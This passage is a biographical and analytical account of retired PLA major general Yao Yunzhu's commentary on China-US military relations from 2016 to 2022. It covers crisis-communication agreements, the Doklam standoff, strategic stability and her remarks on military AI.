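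Two years earlier she had said that outside pressure was forcing China to stop setting the issue aside. China's position had improved greatly since then. By the Pentagon's count, it had added more than 3,200 acres of land to the reefs it held in the Spratly Islands. An international tribunal was about to rule on a case the Philippines had brought against China. A quiet period might well have lowered the risk of a clash, but it would have left China holding its new islands.

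Yao also objected to how other delegates talked about "rules", "norms" and "principles". She thought such general words hid the actual disagreements and let people label China a rule-breaker without checking the details. She had asked Hagel for similar specifics when she told him to name a law. Five weeks after her objection to the delegates' language, the tribunal gave specifics, ruling that much of China's claim had no basis in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. China rejected the ruling.

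### The "new normal"

That September, Yao (2016) argued in *The “New Normal” in China-U.S. Military Relations* that the on-and-off pattern had ended. She wrote that both militaries now understood they had to keep up their ties "even in difficult times". As evidence, she cited the Chinese navy's recent participation in RIMPAC, a large American-led exercise near Hawaii, and visits to China by three senior American commanders, while the two governments were quarreling over the South China Sea and missile defense.

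Yao's optimism had been building for some time. After Xi Jinping and Barack Obama met at Sunnylands, California, in June 2013, she noted in a commentary that both countries had called the summit a great success and that the presidents had discussed military relations. By December 2014 she was agreeing with scholars who called that year the best for military ties since the 1990s. Wang (2014), in *China Expert*, a commentary from Peking University, also saw considerable progress in what had long been the weakest part of the relationship. By 2016 Yao could point to signed agreements and regular exercises.

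Yao wrote that the two militaries were running more than 50 exchange programs a year. In 2014 she had counted more than 70, perhaps by a different method. The programs included visits between military academies, a seminar that the AMS held with the US Army War College, and a search for the remains of American servicemen missing since the Second World War. The two navies practiced together against pirates in the Gulf of Aden, and other units trained for disaster relief and search and rescue. Chinese and American ships had also joined Russian and Norwegian ones in the operation to destroy Syria's chemical weapons.

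Yao attached particular importance to two memorandums of understanding that the defense ministries had agreed on at the end of 2014. Each gained an annex in 2015.

| 2014 memorandum | Annex added in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Each side notifies the other of major military activities | How to use the defense telephone link to give notice of a military crisis |
| Rules of behavior for safety when ships and aircraft meet | Rules for encounters between aircraft |

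She called such measures "crucial stabilizers even in the worst circumstances". They were useful because Chinese and American forces were meeting more often, and a pilot's mistake could start a crisis that neither government wanted. But they governed only how the two sides behaved when they met, so the United States could keep sending ships and aircraft close to China over Chinese objections.

Yao also listed American actions that gave China the impression that the United States was trying to suppress its rise: advanced weapons in the western Pacific, large exercises with allies, naval patrols to assert freedom of navigation in the South China Sea, new access to Philippine bases, a stronger treaty with Japan, and arms sales to China's neighbors. She added the decision to place a THAAD battery, which shoots down ballistic missiles, in South Korea. She wrote that China's vital interest was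 its territory, while that of the United States was the credibility of its promises to allies. This was a fairer account of the dispute than she had given in Singapore, because it acknowledged that Washington had its own reason for its actions.

### The agreements after 2016

The "new normal" did not last. In May 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to that year's RIMPAC exercise, citing the weapons China had placed on its artificial islands. In August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing canceled a planned call between regional commanders and two sets of regular meetings, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the maritime safety talks. In 2016 Yao had cited both sets of meetings as evidence that the relationship had matured. Military ties were again serving as the relief valve she had described in 2014.

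The memorandums stayed in place, but they did not do all that Yao had hoped. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense ministers. Beijing declined, which left the telephone link of little use in that crisis. The encounter rules also did not prevent an increase in risky interceptions. The Pentagon recorded more than 180 by Chinese aircraft against American aircraft between the autumns of 2021 and 2023, more than in the whole previous decade. Chinese officials blamed American reconnaissance near their coast.

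Xi and President Biden agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023. The two defense ministers spoke the following April, which Robertson's *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (2024) called the latest of several reopenings. The maritime talks also resumed, and in 2026 the two sides met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) confirms that in Shanghai they reviewed how each had carried out the encounter rules during the year. Both militaries still treat those rules as in force twelve years after the ministries agreed on them.

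Crisis communication is less settled. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). This suggests that the 2015 annex on the telephone link was not enough. Officials met in Washington on November 2 and 3 and discussed additional channels for use in a crisis, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which drew on the American account. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026), which gave the Chinese account, referred to avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation, almost the same words Hagel had used with Yao in 2013. Neither side announced that the memorandum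 was finished.

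## Retirement and the role at Tsinghua University

Yao probably retired between late September 2016 and late January 2017, at sixty-two. Peking University's profile still listed her as the Center's director on September 26, 2016. Four months later, China-US Focus, a website that publishes Chinese and American commentators, called her a "retired Chinese major general" in its summary of a new article. The site also prints "Retired Major General" beside all her earlier work, including articles from 2013, when she was still appearing in uniform, so that label does not help date her retirement.

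The Hindustan Times (2017) reported that Yao served in the PLA for 45 years, which suggests that she left earlier, in 2015, counting from 1970. The newspaper may have rounded the figure, or Yao may have left active service in 2015 and run the Center for another year. She had handed over the Center by July 2017, when the same newspaper called her the Center's director emeritus, an honorary title for a former head.

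### Her later posts and CISS

Yao remained close to the PLA after retiring. She became a senior advisor to the China Association of Military Science, an academic society with close ties to the AMS, according to CISS. The association founded the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, China's international security conference, in 2006. Yao is also a senior consultant to the forum's secretariat, a post Peking University listed in November 2024 and November 2025. The Asan Institute calls her a "senior advisor" at the forum, probably another translation of the same title.

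Tsinghua University opened CISS in November 2018 with Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, as its founding head. The center studies international security and China's relations with other major powers, and it holds unofficial dialogues with foreign institutes. Some of its work resembles what Yao's researchers did at the AMS. A 2019 CISS digest, for example, summarized what American, Russian, Australian and other think tanks had concluded about the PLA's reforms.

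CISS lists Yao as a member of its academic committee and as an expert for China Forum, its outlet for commentary and interviews. It uses the title "senior fellow" for other people, such as the retired senior colonel Zhou Bo, as in *Zhou Bo* (2023). A senior fellow normally does research for an institution, while members of an academic committee advise it and often work elsewhere. Zhang Tuosheng, who sits on the same committee, is principal researcher at another institute, according to China-US Focus. Yao is sometimes mistaken for a senior fellow at CISS, possibly because she held that title at the AMS.

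### Three articles in 2017

Yao published three articles on China-US Focus in 2017, more than in any earlier year. The January article responded to Rex Tillerson, Donald Trump's nominee for secretary of state. Tillerson had said on January 11 that China should not be allowed access to the islands it had built in the South China Sea (Blanchard and Brunnstrom, 2017, *China says will protect South China Sea sovereignty*). The White House then promised to defend "international territories" there. Yao argued that a military blockade to keep China away from islands it occupied would be an invasion of Chinese territory.

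Taylor Fravel, who had agreed with Yao about the no-first-use pledge in 2013, also thought a blockade would be an act of war. In DW's *Tillerson's tough talk on China*, he added that the United States was probably not prepared to attempt one and that Tillerson could not order it. A blockade can be an act of war whoever owns the islands, but Yao's word "invasion" assumes that China owns them, which several neighbors dispute. Her assumption was especially weak for Mischief Reef, the site of one of China's largest bases. The international tribunal had ruled in 2016 that the reef was naturally under water at high tide, so no country could claim it as territory. The Trump administration never attempted a blockade.

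In June Yao wrote about the new defense secretary James Mattis's first speech at the Shangri-La Dialogue. She concluded in *Reassured or Disappointed?* (2017) that he had kept "all the core ingredients" of Obama's Asia policy and dropped only the labels, such as "rebalance". Mattis promised to strengthen alliances, help partner countries build up their defenses and improve American forces in the region. He also repeated the old target of basing 60 percent of the navy's ships in the Pacific. The Diplomat (2017) found the continuity notable too, and pointed out that the speech had the same three-part structure as one by his predecessor, Ash Carter.

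Yao also noticed some changes. Mattis said the era of "strategic patience" with North Korea was over, referring to Obama's policy of waiting for pressure to work. Yao thought that policy had really been to wait for North Korea to collapse. Mattis also promised arms to Taiwan in a passage about helping "countries" in the region. A Chinese officer in the audience asked whether Washington still had a One China policy, and Mattis confirmed that it did.

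She found his remarks about China more reassuring. He had called it a challenge rather than a threat, and had said that competition need not end in conflict. Yao inferred that Washington would continue to "engage" China while "hedging", or preparing in case engagement failed. This was a fair reading of the speech, but it predicted US policy poorly. By January 2018 the administration had published a national security strategy and a defense strategy that treated China as a rival trying to displace the United States in Asia.

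### The standoff at Doklam

Yao's third article that year was about Doklam, a Himalayan plateau near where China, Bhutan and the Indian state of Sikkim meet. On June 16 Indian troops had crossed the border there to stop Chinese road construction. According to *India and China*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, the road would have brought the PLA closer to the Siliguri corridor, the narrow strip connecting India's northeast to the rest of the country.

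In *The Doklam Standoff* (2017), Yao argued that India had no right to be in Doklam, either for itself or for Bhutan. An 1890 convention between Britain and China had settled the 220-kilometer border between Sikkim and Tibet, and Indian governments had accepted it since independence. India was not Bhutan's treaty ally, and their friendship treaty, revised in 2007, required cooperation but did not authorize either to send troops into a third country. China also controlled the area in practice. Its soldiers patrolled it, and Bhutanese herders paid a "grass tax" to graze there.

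Yao asked how India would respond if China sent troops to defend one of India's neighbors on land that India and that neighbor disputed. She did not name Pakistan, but Indian readers would have thought of Kashmir at once. It was her best argument, because India could hardly accept the same principle in Kashmir.

Her description of Doklam as uncontested was much weaker, because China and Bhutan disputed the plateau even though China and India may not have. Yao acknowledged that China and Bhutan had held 24 rounds of border talks without signing an agreement, and she blamed India for the delay. She did not mention that Bhutan had publicly protested on June 29 that the road violated written agreements to leave the area as it was until the border was settled. If Bhutan was right, China had changed the status quo before India did.

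Yao was blunter in an interview with the Hindustan Times. *China-India*, by the Indian research institute CCAS, dates the interview to July 30, the day before the article appeared. She said that war was unlikely but that a "limited-scale military operation" against the Indian troops was possible. She would not say what kind, though she indicated that China would try to keep it from spreading along the border. She said the party and the PLA were both under great pressure and that "backing off is not an option".

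CCAS noted that Yao's remarks usually reflect the official line, and these clearly did, since Chinese spokesmen were also demanding an unconditional Indian withdrawal. RUSI judged that Beijing wanted New Delhi to take the risk of war seriously, although it thought large-scale fighting unlikely. An interview with a major Indian newspaper was a good way to convey that threat, whether or not anyone had asked Yao to give it.

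Diplomats ended the standoff on August 28 without any such operation. Indian troops left, and China eventually withdrew some of its forces, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Yao had ended her article by citing Prime Minister Narendra Modi's remark that nobody had fired a bullet on the border for four decades, and urging both countries to keep it that way. In June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan Valley, far to the west, and 20 Indians died. A US Defense Department institute put presumed Chinese deaths at 43 (DKI APCSS, 2020), while Beijing later acknowledged four.

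### How Americans were redefining China, 2018

By August 2018 Yao no longer believed American policy was largely unchanged. China and the United States were in a trade war, and she wrote in *Redefining China in the U.S.* (2018) that relations had fallen to their lowest point since the 1990s. Less than two years earlier, she had announced a "new normal" in military relations.

In her account, Trump was responsible for the most abrupt changes, but he was not acting alone. His security advisers saw China as the United States' most formidable rival. Congress had passed a law encouraging official visits between the United States and Taiwan, and its latest defense act barred China from the RIMPAC naval exercise unless China stopped building islands in the South China Sea and removed its weapons from them. The act made it harder for the Pentagon to reverse its own decision to exclude China that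 year.

Yao paid particular attention to American China specialists, who had supported engagement for four decades. Many were disappointed that China had grown so powerful without becoming more like the United States. She warned against assuming they all held the same view, citing a *Foreign Affairs* survey of experts on whether Chinese and American interests were fundamentally incompatible. By her figures, 16 agreed, 18 disagreed and five were neutral. She also cited a Pew survey in which China's overall popularity had fallen, though about half of Americans under 30 still viewed it favorably.

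She concluded that Americans wanted to be tough on China but had not agreed on how. Business leaders opposed the tariffs, for example, and closer alliances would force other Asian countries into difficult choices. She recommended patience and approved of Beijing's preference for "trade frictions" over "trade war", because a war implies that somebody has to win.

On the same day, Axios' *New normal* (2018) quoted Robert Sutter, a former US official, as saying that Congress had "broken the mold" in its support for a harder line. Axios added that the Chinese had been slow to notice. Yao's two articles fit that description, since only fourteen months earlier she had expected the old policy to survive. She had now identified why the shift would probably outlast Trump, but she listed American complaints without considering whether any were justified, in which case patience alone would not have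 removed them.

### Military AI, 2019

Yao spoke about artificial intelligence at the Xiangshan Forum in October 2019. She said that it could make weapons more precise and speed up military decisions. Machines could also take soldiers' places in combat and save their lives, which might make war more acceptable, but for the same reason "it also makes war easier". Huang, in *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more acceptable*, reported that Lora Saalman of the EastWest Institute, an American policy institute, shared her concern and thought that an AI arms race could destabilize the world. (Huang still called Yao the Center's director, more than two years after she had become director emeritus.)

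Her argument depends on governments' reluctance to lose their own soldiers. Replacing soldiers with machines would weaken that restraint most against an opponent that could not strike back at anything the government valued. China and the United States would still fear escalation because they could do each other enormous damage.

In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not address the conventional wars that worried Yao. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, welcomed the agreement but pointed out that it was nonbinding and that AI could still distort the information leaders use to make such decisions.

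CISS and the Brookings Institution in Washington have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Yao's seat on the CISS academic committee does not mean she took part. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, one of a set of essays by participants, proposed ways to decide which AI risks the two governments should tackle first. In the same set, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, suggested that both countries promise to require a human decision before any weapon is fired in routine encounters between their forces.

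### A list for cooperation, 2021

Three months after Biden took office, Yao published *A China-U.S. Cooperation Checklist* (2021). According to CNA's *Views from the Peoples Republic of China on US China Relations*, many Chinese experts at first saw the new administration as a window of opportunity but later decided its policy was not fundamentally different from Trump's. Yao had modest hopes, writing that the two countries could no longer rely on trust to avoid a crisis and that this made rules and procedures more important.

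Yao put crisis management first, arguing that the two militaries should update their rules for close encounters at sea and in the air and agree on how to use their communication channels in an emergency. She then proposed talks on "strategic stability", a Cold War term for a balance in which neither side has a reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. Washington and Moscow had based that balance on their nuclear arsenals. Yao wanted a broader version that would also cover missile defenses, satellites and cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. Her 2009 proposal for "joint assurances" had covered only conventional attacks.

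She did not think stability had to depend on mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. She mentioned "mutual denial" and "mutual vulnerability" as alternatives but defined neither. "Mutual vulnerability" is not obviously an alternative, since both sides are also vulnerable under mutual assured destruction.

Yao rejected the Trump administration's attempt to bring China into disarmament talks with Russia, calling it neither fair nor practical. She preferred joint declarations, including one by the five recognized nuclear powers that a nuclear war cannot be won. She wanted all nuclear-armed states to adopt either no first use or the "sole purpose" policy Biden had promised as a candidate, under which nuclear weapons would serve only to deter or answer a nuclear attack. She also proposed common rules for the military use of space, cyber and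 AI technology.

Joel Wuthnow, a specialist on the PLA at the US National Defense University, replied the following month in *Improving US-China Crisis Communications* (2021). He called Yao one of China's leading authorities on crisis management and found her proposals on strategic stability and new technologies encouraging. But he expected little from further agreements on ships and aircraft, which she had put at the top of her list. He argued that detailed rules already existed and that China had a reason to ignore them, because dangerous interceptions helped it discourage American operations near its coast. Chinese officers had refused to attend maritime safety talks in December 2020. He thought talks on nuclear weapons, space and cyberspace were more promising, because the rules there were vaguer and both countries were vulnerable.

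Wuthnow had the stronger case on encounters, since risky interceptions increased over the next two years. The five nuclear powers issued the declaration Yao wanted in January 2022, but Biden never adopted a sole-purpose policy. Wuthnow had hoped for nuclear talks, and Chinese and American officials did hold arms control talks in November 2023, but Beijing suspended them the following July over American arms sales to Taiwan.

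The phrase "strategic stability" has been more successful than the talks. Wang and Jiang (2026), in *特朗普2.0时期的中美战略相持与中国的战略运筹* (on China's strategy toward the United States in Trump's second term), write of a "constructive" relationship of strategic stability between the two countries. They apply the term to the whole relationship, whereas Yao used it to mean a military balance. In June of that year, Swaine (2026), an American specialist on China, still asked in *Will China and the United States Pursue Strategic Stability?* whether the two countries would seek it.

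### The warning in Hainan, 2022

In November 2022, Yao spoke to researchers from 20 countries and regions at a symposium in the southern island province of Hainan on maritime cooperation. She said that confrontation between China and the United States was still growing, which made it "difficult to ignore the possibility of a maritime military conflict". Amber Wang reported in *Worsening China-US relations 'raise risk' of conflict in Asia-Pacific* that Yao also feared an arms race that would make the whole region less secure.

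Yao thought a conflict could begin with an accident, because Chinese and American ships and aircraft met so often, or with an American challenge to China's "core interests", which Beijing always says include Taiwan. The agreements she had promoted since 2014 dealt only with accidents.

She added that neither country wanted a conflict and that they still had a strategic channel for managing crises. Xi and Biden met in Indonesia that month. But Beijing had canceled several regular military meetings in August, so officers had fewer ways to deal with the accidents she had warned about.
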